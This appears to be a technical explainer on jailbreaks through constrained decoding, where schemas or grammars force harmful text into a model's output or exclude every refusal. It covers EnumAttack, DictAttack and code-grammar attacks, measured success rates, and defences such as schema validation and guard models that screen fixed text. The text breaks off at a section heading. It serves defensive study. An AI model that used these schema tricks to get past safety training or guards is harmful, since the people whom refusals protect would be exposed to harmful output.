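# Defences against constrained-decoding jailbreaks: schema validation, screening of enumerated options, and output checks

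## How constrained decoding works and how it can block a refusal

Constrained decoding makes a large language model generate text that always fits a given format. Software developers use it when another program will read the output, such as a booking system that expects a date and a number and can't process ordinary prose. The developer supplies a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the allowed output. "Grammar" is a more general term that also covers programming languages. At each step of generation, the software that runs the model excludes any continuation that would violate the description.

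Constrained decoding gives whoever writes the schema some control over what the model writes. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is any technique that gets round that training. Most jailbreaks rely on the wording of the prompt, but a constrained-decoding attack uses the schema or grammar, which can put harmful text into the output or leave the model no permitted way to refuse.

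### From schema to token mask

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it and runs the model again. Nothing in this loop guarantees that the output will follow a required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), which announced the company's version of constrained decoding, reports that a GPT-4 model from 2023 produced matching output less than 40% of the time on OpenAI's test of complicated schemas. A newer model with extra training on schemas reached 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

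Most interfaces accept schemas written in JSON Schema, a standard for describing data in JSON, the text format in which programs commonly exchange data. A schema for restaurant bookings might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": { "type": "string" },
    "party_size": { "type": "integer" },
    "seating": { "type": "string", "enum": ["indoor", "terrace", "bar"] }
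  },
  "required": ["name", "party_size", "seating"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The output has to be an object with exactly these three fields. The name can be any text. The seating field has an enum, a fixed list of strings, and the model must write one of the three enumerated options. If a customer asks for a table by the window, the model still has to write indoor, terrace or bar, because the restaurant's software accepts no other value.

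To enforce this, OpenAI's software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that covers every valid output. In 2024 that took under ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one, after which the software could reuse the result. At each step, a component that *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) calls the completion engine tries adding each token in the vocabulary to the text so far. It returns a 1 for each token that keeps the output valid and a 0 for each that does not. This list is the token mask, and it changes as the text grows. At the start of a booking it allows little besides an opening brace. Inside the name it allows almost anything, and at the start of the seating value it allows only tokens that begin one of the three options.

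The software sets the probability of every excluded token to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. Write *h* for the prompt plus the output so far, *p(v | h)* for the probability the model gives to token *v*, and *A(h)* for the set of tokens the mask allows. The software then draws the next token from

$$q(v \mid h) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v \mid h)}{\alpha(h)} & \text{if } v \in A(h) \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where} \quad \alpha(h) = \sum_{a \in A(h)} p(a \mid h).$$

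The quantity α(h) is the allowed mass: the total probability that the model itself gave to the tokens the mask lets through. (Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass.)

Masking keeps the relative odds among the allowed tokens but discards their absolute probabilities. Suppose a model receives a request that its safety training covers. For the first token of its reply, it assigns a probability of 0.90 to a token that opens a refusal, 0.04 to an opening brace and 0.06 to all other tokens combined. If a schema allows only the brace, the brace's probability becomes 0.04 / 0.04 = 1, and the software always writes it. If the schema also allowed a token with a probability of 0.01, the brace's probability would be 0.80 and the other token's 0.20.

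Reddy and colleagues measure how far a mask pushes the output away from the model's own distribution. For a single step, the distance is log(1/α), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure for comparing probability distributions. It is zero when the mask changes nothing and about 3.2 in the toy step, and the distances add up over the whole reply. Masking can also cause errors on harmless tasks. In one of their examples, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the final answer in a JSON field. Under the mask it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, but it got the right answer, 14, when it first wrote a free draft. The allowed mass stayed below 0.53 throughout the masked reply and was near zero for the first few tokens, because the model would normally have opened with ordinary prose. A low allowed mass therefore doesn't prove that a schema has suppressed a refusal,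 and an alarm based on it alone would also flag harmless requests like this one.

### Two weaknesses

A schema can put text into the output that the model did not choose. If "terrace" were the only entry in the restaurant's seating list, the model would write "terrace" every time, even if it gave the word a very low probability. The word then becomes part of *h*, and every later token depends on it. Nothing in *h* distinguishes the word, which came from somebody else, from the model's own earlier output.

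Fixed text is any string written into a schema, including enumerated options, constants, field names, descriptions and patterns. Some of this text never appears in the output but can still affect it, because the model may read the schema as well as being constrained by it. OpenAI trained its models to understand schemas for this reason. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats even the wording of field names as a way to give a model instructions.

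The other weakness is that a schema can exclude every refusal. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, put this formally. Let *R* be the set of refusals the model has learned and *L(G)* the set of outputs that grammar *G* accepts. If the two sets have no member in common, then

$$R \cap L(G) = \emptyset \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Pr(\text{output} \in R) = 0.$$

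Constrained decoding leaves the model itself unchanged. The model may assign a refusal 90% probability at the first step, as in the toy example, but the mask reduces the chance of getting one to zero. The model also can't end its reply early, because the mask blocks the end-of-reply token until the output is complete.

Some schemas are less strict. The name field in the booking schema could hold the sentence "I can't help with that", although the restaurant would treat it as a guest's name. The decoding software can also make an exception for refusals. OpenAI's interface had a separate refusal value from launch, and according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema. Whether a model can refuse under a mask therefore depends partly on the provider's software.

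Leaving refusal off a list of answers can make a model less likely to refuse, even when no mask enforces the list. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions as multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful, and gave them to 14 models as ordinary prompts that the models were free to decline. On the Chinese versions, GPT-4o gave harmful help in 1.0% of cases when the question was open-ended and in 31.0% when it was asked to pick an option and explain the choice. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 0% to 72.3%. GPT-5 peaked at 1.7% on these human-written questions but reached 82.7% on a set that it had generated itself. All of these models have since been superseded. The prompts varied in more than the list of options, so the experiment does not isolate one cause, but it suggests that the format has often already made refusal less likely before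 a mask blocks it.

### Why safety training is exposed to both

Safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The safety-trained and base models differed sharply over the first few tokens and rather little after that. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

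They then tested the effect of those opening words by starting the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, with no safety training. When they started the safety-trained models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. They call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to the training data. People who write example replies for training do not naturally write one that starts to comply and then refuses. Reinforcement learning, which scores replies the model has generated itself, seldom produces such a case either, because the model has already learned to open with a refusal.

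*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why training concentrates on the opening tokens of a refusal. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", even a model without safety training finds the rest of the refusal easy to predict. If the model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal at that position is at most *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant that depends on the model. This limit shrinks as ε does, leaving most of the training signal at the opening tokens. The measured probabilities fit this explanation only loosely, as those for later tokens were around 0.5, well below the near-certainty assumed in the proof.

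Both weaknesses undermine this kind of training because it acts on only the first few tokens of a reply. A mask that excludes refusals removes those tokens, and fixed text carries the reply past them, to a point where the trained model behaves much like the untrained one. Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage placed in the middle of a refusal can turn the rest of the reply harmful. A schema can place fixed text anywhere in the output, so strengthening the opening of a refusal would not be enough.

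Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, measured this effect in one model, Phi-3.5-MoE. When a harmful request was made in plain form, the model gave refusal a probability of nearly 100%. Asking for the reply in JSON cut that by about half. Putting harmful fixed text in the schema eliminated direct refusals, but harmless continuations remained likely until the researchers applied further pressure. In this model at least, neither the JSON format nor the fixed text was enough by itself to ensure a harmful reply.

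Newer training methods affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models keep an internal assessment of safety throughout generation, but their output often doesn't reflect it. Still, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) described current safety training as shallow, in much the same terms as Qi and colleagues had two years earlier.

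### Who controls the schema

A defender can check the structure of the schema, screen its fixed text, examine the prompt and schema together, keep a refusal available during decoding, classify the output, or train the model. Which of these are possible depends on who writes the schema and who runs the model.

Usually, a developer writes the schema once, ships it inside an application, and sends it to a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI. An honest developer can review the schema before release, and the hosting company can apply all six defences. If the developer is the attacker, the company loses the developer's help but can still apply all six, because every request passes through its servers with the schema included.

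Some applications let their users shape the schema. A form builder, for instance, may let customers type in their own answer options. The developer then has the first chance to block a harmful schema, and can limit users to approved schemas or let them fill in only the options. If the developer passes along whatever users write, the hosting company receives schemas through a legitimate account without knowing who wrote them.

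Schemas can also come from third parties. When an AI agent calls an outside tool, the tool's supplier often provides the schema for the call, commonly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes schemas that constrain these tool inputs as well as the model's replies. The user may be the victim of such a schema, since neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote it and possibly neither has read it. The developer can review each tool's schema when installing the tool and refuse later changes, and the hosting company's checks still apply.

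Defence is hardest when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang have constrained decoding built in, and the person running them can remove any check outside the model. The only defence left is the model's training, and the same person can retrain the model. Zhang, Lu and Li rely only on training for hosted models too, arguing that checks at the time of use add delay. Their approach is a reasonable way to test what training can do alone, but the added delay is a weaker reason for a hosting company to go without the other five defences.

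### The attacks and their discovery

Three attacks recur in the research. EnumAttack states the harmful request openly in the schema's fixed text and keeps the prompt innocent-looking. DictAttack splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looks harmful alone. The third attack restricts the output to the ordinary grammar of a programming language, which contains nothing harmful but does not allow a refusal in plain English. Zhang, Lu and Li report that this attack raised attack success by more than 30 percentage points on average across ten models.

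OpenAI launched Structured Outputs on 6 August 2024, and the first public report of an attack followed later that year. Aman Priyanshu of Robust Intelligence, a security company that is now part of Cisco, found the weakness within hours of the launch and tested it on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse. Cisco's *Bypassing OpenAI's Structured Outputs* reports that harmful answers rose from 12.4% with normal requests to 52.9% with a schema designed for the attack, while appropriate refusals fell from 59.6% to 30.2%. The report does not distinguish whether the remaining refusals came from OpenAI's separate refusal value or from a schema that left room for them.

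Academic work followed in 2025. A February preprint described a jailbreak through structured-output interfaces. In March, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (a different group from Zhang, Lu and Li) posted the first paper to define constrained-decoding attacks as a separate class. They had told OpenAI and Google about the problem early that year. They presented the final version in November 2026 at CCS, a leading computer security conference. It reports average success rates of 94.3% to 99.5% for DictAttack on four models with no schema check in place. The four include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

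The CCS version leaves out Anthropic's models on the ground that Anthropic offered no comparable interface. That reason is out of date, because Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced one on 14 November 2025. The interface left beta in February 2026.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that get past all checks and yield harmful output. A request that gets past every check but produces gibberish counts as a failed attack. Researchers usually have another language model judge the output, but their criteria for success differ. Zhang and colleagues require an answer that serves the harmful purpose. Zhang, Lu and Li count code that carries out any part of a malicious request, and Chen and colleagues count a reply that argues for a harmful option. The ASRs in these papers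 are therefore not directly comparable.

For guards there are two further measures. The detection rate is the share of attack requests that a guard flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags by mistake. If a guard checks requests before the model answers and blocks whatever it flags, then

$$\text{guarded ASR} = (1 - \text{detection rate}) \times \text{unguarded ASR}.$$

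This holds only if detection is independent of whether the attack would have worked. Suppose 60 of 100 attack requests would succeed without a guard, and the guard flags 50 of the 100. If it flags half of the attacks that would have worked and half of the rest, 30 still succeed, as the formula predicts. But clumsy attacks may be easier to spot. If the guard flags all 40 that would have failed anyway and only 10 of the others, 50 succeed. If it flags only attacks that would have worked, 10 succeed. A 50% detection rate can therefore leave a guarded ASR anywhere from 10% to 50%.

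Zhang and colleagues use this relation in the CCS paper and say the guarded ASR follows from it. For DictAttack, every guarded figure across seven models and five sets of test requests is within a tenth of a percentage point of the unguarded figure times 0.983. They seem to have applied a single detection rate of 1.7% throughout. If so, the guarded figures were calculated rather than measured, and cannot confirm that detection and success are independent. The EnumAttack figures fit the relation less closely, and are off by about one percentage point on AdvBench, one of the five sets.

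The false-positive rate often determines whether a guard is practical to use, even though it does not appear in the formula. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A guard with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate stops 90 attacks but also blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests.

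## Checking the structure of a schema before it is used

When a request includes a schema, software called a validator checks the schema before the server compiles it into a mask. OpenAI and Anthropic both run validators. They check a schema's form, such as its size, its depth and the features it uses, but not what its text means. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much these checks lower the attack success rate, and there are good reasons to expect a small effect.

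### From arrival to compilation

The validator first parses the schema into a data structure, rejecting it if the text is malformed, for example because a brace is missing. It should also reject any object that contains the same key twice. Some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so a validator and a compiler that use different parsers could read the same text as different schemas.

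Next, the validator confirms that the result is legal JSON Schema by testing it against the standard's metaschema, a schema that describes schemas. This catches a misspelt type such as "strnig", but not a misspelt keyword, because the standard lets software ignore keywords it doesn't recognise.

A strict validator rejects every keyword that the decoding software can't enforce. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, ran four open-source decoding libraries through the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar, the library that vLLM used by default, failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories, but in 38 it allowed at least one output that the schema forbids. A library like this may accept a rule such as "at most 60 characters" without applying it, so a developer who added the rule as a precaution is unprotected and gets no warning.

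Finally, the validator limits the size of schemas, because some take very long to compile. In a separate speed test by Geng and colleagues, another library, Outlines, typically took 3 to 8 seconds to compile a schema, while a third library, Guidance, took about a hundredth of a second or less. Schemas with certain features, including enums, often took Outlines between 40 seconds and 10 minutes.

These checks have to run on the server. Anthropic's Java library also checks schemas on the developer's computer, which helps catch mistakes early, but the developer can turn that check off with a single setting.

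### The limits, applied to a booking

This longer version of the restaurant's booking schema limits the party size and adds an optional field for occasions such as birthdays.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": { "type": "string" },
    "party_size": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 12 },
    "seating": { "type": "string", "enum": ["indoor", "terrace", "bar"] },
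    "occasion": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "What the guests are celebrating, if anything"
    }
  },
  "required": ["name", "party_size", "seating"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema parses and is valid JSON Schema. The table compares it with the rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's current developer guides. A dash means the guide has no such rule.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Booking schema |
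|---|---|---|---|
| Fields (object properties) in total | 5,000 | – | 4 |
| Levels of nesting | 10 | – | 1 |
| Enumerated options in total | 1,000 | – | 3 |
| Characters in names, enumerated options and constants | 120,000 | – | 45 |
| Optional fields | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| Fields with alternative types | – | 16 | 1 |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Allowed | Not allowed | Used once |
| Fields that the schema doesn't list | Schema must forbid them | Schema must forbid them | Forbidden |

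The schema fails at both companies, for different reasons. OpenAI requires every field to appear in the "required" list, and "occasion" is missing from it. The developer can add it, and the model can still write null when there is no occasion. Anthropic allows the optional field but returns an error because of the minimum and maximum. If the developer removes those two keywords, Anthropic accepts the schema, but the restaurant's own software then has to catch a booking for 500 people.

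OpenAI also limits any single enum with more than 250 strings to a total of 15,000 characters. Anthropic allows up to 20 strict tools (tools whose inputs must match a schema) per request, limits the compiled grammar to an unpublished size, and stops compilation after 180 seconds.

Anthropic's guide says its limits exist because of compilation time. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the compiled grammar, so if 24 of them doubled the same part, that part would become about 17 million times as large. OpenAI's guide attributes missing features to "performance or technical reasons" and gives no reason for its numerical limits. Neither company says it set any of these limits for safety. Anthropic's guide has only one rule about the text a schema may contain, and it concerns privacy. Developers who handle American patients' records must keep health information out of field names, enumerated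 options, constants and patterns, because Anthropic stores schemas for up to 24 hours without the protections it gives to messages.

The limits are far too generous to keep out harmful text. A sentence of 100 characters uses less than a thousandth of OpenAI's allowance, and some fixed text doesn't count towards it. In the booking schema, the count includes the 45 characters of field names and options but not the 44 characters of the description. The rules also couldn't detect a wrong option. If somebody replaced "bar" with "rooftop" in the schema for a restaurant with no roof terrace, the count would rise from 45 to 49 and the schema would still pass.

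Strict rules also block schemas from honest developers. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, nearly all from real software, and submitted most of them to several decoding systems. OpenAI's interface accepted 89% of the schemas written for function calls, where a model passes data to another program. It accepted only 30% of the smaller schemas from public code repositories, 13% of the medium-sized ones and 9% of the large ones. XGrammar accepted 91%, 79% and 69% of those three groups. When OpenAI accepted a schema, its output matched that schema in at least 92% of cases, compared with 41% to 87% for XGrammar, though the two ran different models. These figures date from January 2025, and OpenAI may support more features now. Most of the rejected developers could presumably rewrite their schemas, as the restaurant did, but a company that tightened its rules further for safety would add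 to an already heavy burden on developers.

### Schemas that crash the server

Apart from screening for harmful text, validation can stop a badly formed or very large schema from taking down the server for everyone. In vLLM before version 0.9.0, a request with an invalid schema shut down the whole server, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Deeply nested grammars crashed XGrammar until version 0.1.32, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2025-58446 Detail* (2025) describes an XGrammar release that became extremely slow on grammars of more than 100,000 characters.

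More recent problems involve regular expressions, which describe text patterns compactly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that vLLM passed users' expressions to XGrammar and Outlines with no time limit. A check in front of Outlines rejected some risky features but did not estimate complexity, so a single request could still hang the server. Version 0.24.0 fixed this, but a month later NVD's *CVE-2026-73556 Detail* (2026) reported a similar gap in a third library. A time limit like Anthropic's is therefore a useful backstop for the other rules. The cache of compiled grammars also needs a limit, because a time limit would not have stopped the problem in GitLab's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025), where a stream of small, valid schemas, each slightly different, filled the server's memory with these grammars.

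### Stricter policies

A developer who knows in advance which schemas an application needs can refuse all others. The server stores a hash of each approved schema, a short fingerprint computed from its text, and rejects any request whose schema does not match a stored hash. Comparing hashes also shows whether the supplier of an outside tool has changed its schema since it was reviewed.

Several details can undermine this:

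- **Field order.** Programs often sort the keys of a JSON document before hashing it, because order has no meaning in JSON. But OpenAI's models write the fields in the order in which the schema lists them, so sorting would give two schemas with different outputs the same hash.
- **Descriptions.** Anthropic reuses a compiled grammar when only names or descriptions have changed. That is safe for compiling, since descriptions don't affect the mask, but an approved list that worked the same way would miss new instructions written into a description.
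- **Outside references.** JSON Schema lets a schema refer to another one at a web address, whose owner can change it after approval. Anthropic rejects such references.
- **Automatic rewriting.** Anthropic's libraries can alter a schema to remove unsupported features before sending it, so the developer has to hash the version that the server receives.

Where customers need some choice, the developer can write a fixed template and let them fill in parts of it. *Enum restrictions in strict JSON schemas for responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes one such case. A developer let customers set the enumerated options, and OpenAI rejected a schema because one option contained a double quotation mark. The developer could not find the rule in the documentation. Another participant guessed that the decoding software had trouble distinguishing a quotation mark inside an option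 from the one that ends it, which again would be a technical reason and not a safety one.

A developer can set much stricter rules than OpenAI does. The restaurant's form builder might allow twelve options of up to 30 characters each, with only letters, digits and spaces, which leaves customers at most 360 characters. The program should insert the options with a JSON library rather than paste them into the schema as text, because a pasted quotation mark could end the string early and let a customer add rules to the schema. The options can still spell out something harmful, so they also need the kind of screening described in the next section.

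Both policies assume that end users can't send raw schemas, and many applications have no reason to let them. A hosting company, however, sells a service that accepts other people's schemas. It could ask each developer to register schemas in advance, but a malicious developer would register a malicious one. Approved lists therefore protect an application from its users and suppliers much better than they protect a hosting company from its customers.

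Developers and hosting companies can choose which kinds of format description to accept. Zhang, Lu and Li name OpenAI and Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, as providers that accept user-supplied grammars as well as JSON Schema. If an application needs only JSON Schema, turning off free-form grammars should block the attack that uses a programming language's grammar, at least in the form they tested. JSON Schema can't express the full grammar of a language such as Python, and a model can still refuse in an ordinary text field. Regular expressions are worth turning off too, because the jailbreak from February 2025 used them, according to Zhang and colleagues. A ban has to include the "pattern" keyword, which puts a regular expression inside a JSON schema and which both OpenAI and Anthropic support. These restrictions wouldn't affect EnumAttack and DictAttack, which need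 only ordinary JSON Schema.

### Two untested heuristics

Zhang and colleagues suggest two warning signs that need little computation and fall between checking form and checking meaning. One is an unusual ratio of fixed text to structure. The other is a mismatch between the subject of the prompt and that of the schema. They give both in a single line of their CCS paper, without a formula or threshold, and did not measure either.

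The ratio could flag harmless schemas and miss harmful ones. Suppose a validator divides the number of characters of fixed text by the number of fields. The booking schema has 89 characters, including the description, and four fields, so its ratio is about 22. Adding a fifth field with 100 characters of fixed text, enough for a harmful sentence, raises the ratio to about 38. A harmless form with a single field called "city" and a list of 200 cities, averaging eight letters each, has a ratio of 1,604. Any threshold low enough to catch the sentence would also flag the list of cities, and an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it by adding empty fields.

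Checking for a mismatch in subject between prompt and schema seems better suited to detecting EnumAttack, which pairs an innocent-looking prompt with a harmful schema. A validator could measure the mismatch with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. But legitimate applications often have prompts and schemas with little in common. A help desk may use one schema, with fields for urgency and department, for messages on any subject. In one of OpenAI's examples, the instruction is only to extract entities from a text, while the schema has fields for colours and animals.

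Zhang and colleagues warn of false positives. Their example is a safety researcher who asks a model to judge whether an answer is harmful, using a schema that contains the harmful question and answer. An attacker can copy that layout exactly. The heuristics could still be useful for choosing which schemas get a slower, more compute-intensive check, where a false alarm would waste some computing time but not lose a customer. Somebody would first have to measure how often the heuristics flag schemas in ordinary traffic.

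### Well-formed schemas that do harm

The tests in the CCS paper suggest indirectly that the existing rules achieve little. Zhang and colleagues attacked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own interfaces, where a schema that breaks the rules normally produces an error and no output. Nearly every DictAttack request succeeded when nothing checked the schema's content, so its schemas must have satisfied whatever structural rules OpenAI and Google had. The experiment didn't include tests without those rules, so it can't show whether they stopped other, clumsier attacks. The large reductions the paper reports for EnumAttack came from classifying the schema's text, not from checking its structure.

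Ordinary code grammars are even harder for a validator to catch, because they contain nothing suspicious. The standard Python grammar is valid, compiles, and has no fixed text beyond the language's own words and symbols. Both heuristics would also pass it, since it is nearly all structure and fits any prompt that asks for code. Yet Zhang, Lu and Li found that it raised GPT-5's ASR from 32.1% to 55.5% on RMCBench, a set of requests for malicious code. When they narrowed the grammar slightly to exclude a harmless reply that the model often gave instead, the ASR rose to 70.3%. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, the three figures were 27.8%, 53.5% and 63.8%.

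These numbers come closest to measuring the effect of an approved list. A list containing only the standard grammar would have excluded the narrowed one, and GPT-5's ASR would presumably have stayed at 55.5%, about 15 points lower than with the narrowed grammar. That is a worthwhile gain, but even the standard grammar leaves the ASR 23 points higher than with no grammar.

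## Screening enumerated options and other fixed text in the schema

A content check would find nothing suspicious in a Python grammar, but EnumAttack states its harmful request openly in the schema's fixed text, where a guard model can find it. In the one published test, a guard that read the schema cut EnumAttack's average attack success rate from 95.8% to 7.9%. Nobody seems to have measured how many legitimate schemas such a guard would block.

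### Guards that read only the prompt

Many services already screen prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is enough using JBShield, a 2025 guard that checks a model's internal state for the patterns of known attacks while it processes a prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, five ordinary jailbreaks had success rates of 2.7% to 100% without JBShield and at most 0.85% with it.

The researchers then moved the same requests into EnumAttack schemas. The attack success rate on each of the five sets was the same, to a tenth of a percentage point, with and without JBShield. With JBShield running, EnumAttack's success rate on AdvBench ranged from 95.8% to 100% across nine models. Three of the nine were proprietary models whose internal states outsiders can't read, so the researchers presumably ran JBShield on a stand-in for those. Even so, one would expect this result from any guard that checks only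 an innocent-looking prompt.

### Collecting the text

A screener for fixed text runs after the validator has parsed the schema and before the server compiles it. It could work like this:

1. Walk through the whole schema, including nested objects, lists of alternatives and shared definitions.
2. Collect every enumerated option, constant, default value, field name, description and pattern.
3. Join the strings that would follow one another in the output.
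4. Send both the separate strings and the joined text to a guard model.
5. Block the request if the guard flags any of them.

The table shows what a screener might collect from a restaurant's schema.

| Fixed text | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Field name | "seating" | The mask puts it in the output |
| Constant | "Europe/Paris" | The mask puts it in the output |
| Enumerated option | "terrace" | The model can choose it |
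| Pattern | "^T[0-9]+$", for table numbers | The model can write any text that matches |
| Default value | "indoor" | The model may read it |
| Description | "What the guests are celebrating, if anything" | The model may read it |

Screening only the enumerated options would leave the other rows unchecked, and some of them can do the same job as an enum. JSON Schema has several ways to write one restriction. Each of these lines limits the seating field to the same three words:

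```json
{ "enum": ["indoor", "terrace", "bar"] }
{ "anyOf": [{ "const": "indoor" }, { "const": "terrace" }, { "const": "bar" }] }
{ "type": "string", "pattern": "^(indoor|terrace|bar)$" }
```

Schema text can also influence a model when the mask does not force it into the output. *BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) studied a jailbreak that asks a model to predict the output of a short program containing a schema. Replacing the schema's suggestive field names with neutral ones such as "field_1" lowered the average attack success rate on three models from 94% to 66%. The schemas were part of the prompt and were used without a mask, so the effect came entirely from what the models read.

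Tool schemas contain a lot of fixed text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) surveyed 1,856 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, and every one had a name, a description and an input schema. A check limited to enums would skip the name and description of every tool.

JSON allows a letter to be written as a numeric code, so "b\u0061r" and "bar" are the same string, and a screener that searches the raw text could miss a word that the model will write normally. Parsing the schema first solves this. The validator may accept keywords it doesn't recognise, and the model may still read their contents, so it is safer to collect every string except the standard's own vocabulary, such as "type" and "integer", than to look only in known places. Patterns are harder to screen because a regular expression can describe a sentence without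 containing it in readable form, which is another reason to turn them off where an application doesn't need them.

Joining the fields' text is necessary because a sentence may run across several fields, none of them objectionable alone. This is easy when each field has only one permitted value, but when fields offer choices, the number of possible outputs grows too fast to check. Ten fields with ten options each allow ten billion combinations. A screener can show the guard each full list of options, but not every sentence a model could assemble from them. DictAttack escapes this check for a related reason, since its request is readable only when the schema and the prompt are combined.

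Screening should add little computation, because applications normally send the same schema with every request. The server can screen a schema once and store the verdict under a hash of its full text, including descriptions. It then has to call the guard model only for new or altered schemas.

Software that inspects schemas for other purposes already exists. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for the Model Context Protocol, describes several scanners, including MCP-Scan and one from Cisco, that examine a tool's metadata before an agent uses the tool. They check for hidden instructions and signs of tampering, not for harmful requests in general. Their developers could presumably add a guard model easily.

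### EnumAttack with and without a schema guard

Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model, to check the schemas sent to three models. They took harmful requests from five public test sets. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) without the schema guard, then with it.

| Test set | Requests | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
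| AdvBench | 520 | 100.0% → 3.4% | 99.0% → 3.4% | 95.8% → 3.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 311 | 99.4% → 5.1% | 98.1% → 5.1% | 81.2% → 4.2% |
| HarmBench | 100 | 100.0% → 7.0% | 100.0% → 7.0% | 92.0% → 7.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 100.0% → 8.0% | 97.0% → 8.0% | 92.0% → 8.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 96.4% → 16.6% | 96.4% → 16.8% | 89.5% → 15.5% |

With the guard in place, attack success rates hardly vary between models. On HarmBench, 7 of the 100 requests succeeded against each of the three models. They were probably the same seven, because the guard checks the schema before the model receives it, so its misses don't depend on which model is used. All three models are now out of date, but the guard's age matters more here. Nobody seems to have published EnumAttack results with a newer guard checking the schema.

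With the schema guard in place, EnumAttack usually succeeded less often than plain prompts, which removes most of the reason to use it. When the researchers put the same requests to the three models as plain prompts, about 21% succeeded on average. The exception was AdvBench on the two OpenAI models, which gave harmful answers to only 1.2% and 2.1% of the plain requests.

SORRY-Bench had by far the highest remaining ASR, at about 16%. It covers 44 categories of request, compared with 10 in JailbreakBench and 3 in HarmBench. Guard models are trained on a limited list of harms, so some SORRY-Bench requests may fall outside Llama Guard's list. Others may not look harmful enough to flag. Llama Guard 3 also missed 34.5% of harmful items on the benchmarks in *Safety-Flag* (2026), and ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, missed 50.2%. The paper notes that dedicated guards can miss more when content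 goes beyond the categories they document.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three guards on the AdvBench schemas. Llama Guard 3 detected 97.7% of them, OpenAI's moderation service 90.2%, and GPT-4o, used as a guard, 100%. The Llama Guard 3 figure doesn't quite match the table. An attack has to escape the guard to succeed, so the ASR should be at most 2.3%, or 12 of the 520 requests, but the table reports 3.4%, or about 18 requests, for attacks on GPT-4o. The two numbers may come from separate runs, and the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

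A bigger concern is that AdvBench requests are blunt, and blunt requests are the easiest to catch. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested guards on 647 harmful requests, each written at three levels of bluntness. With each guard's threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the bluntest versions, 77% of the middle ones and only 15% of the softest. The EnumAttack test included no requests reworded to get past the guard, so 97.7% is probably close to a best case.

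Anyone repeating the test would need to check that the guard receives the schema the attacker sends, rather than the original AdvBench sentence. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined the code that researchers use to evaluate guards and found a similar risk in a popular benchmark of jailbreaks hidden in images. The benchmark stores the plain request beside the disguised version without labelling which is which, so an evaluator could easily give a guard the plain one and overstate its detection rate.

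Outside researchers can't easily check the EnumAttack figures. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues offer the full test software, including the guard code, only to academics who apply for it. They also say they can't see what protections OpenAI and Google have added since learning of the attack in early 2025. Either company may already screen schemas in this way.

### Why the guard should read extracted text

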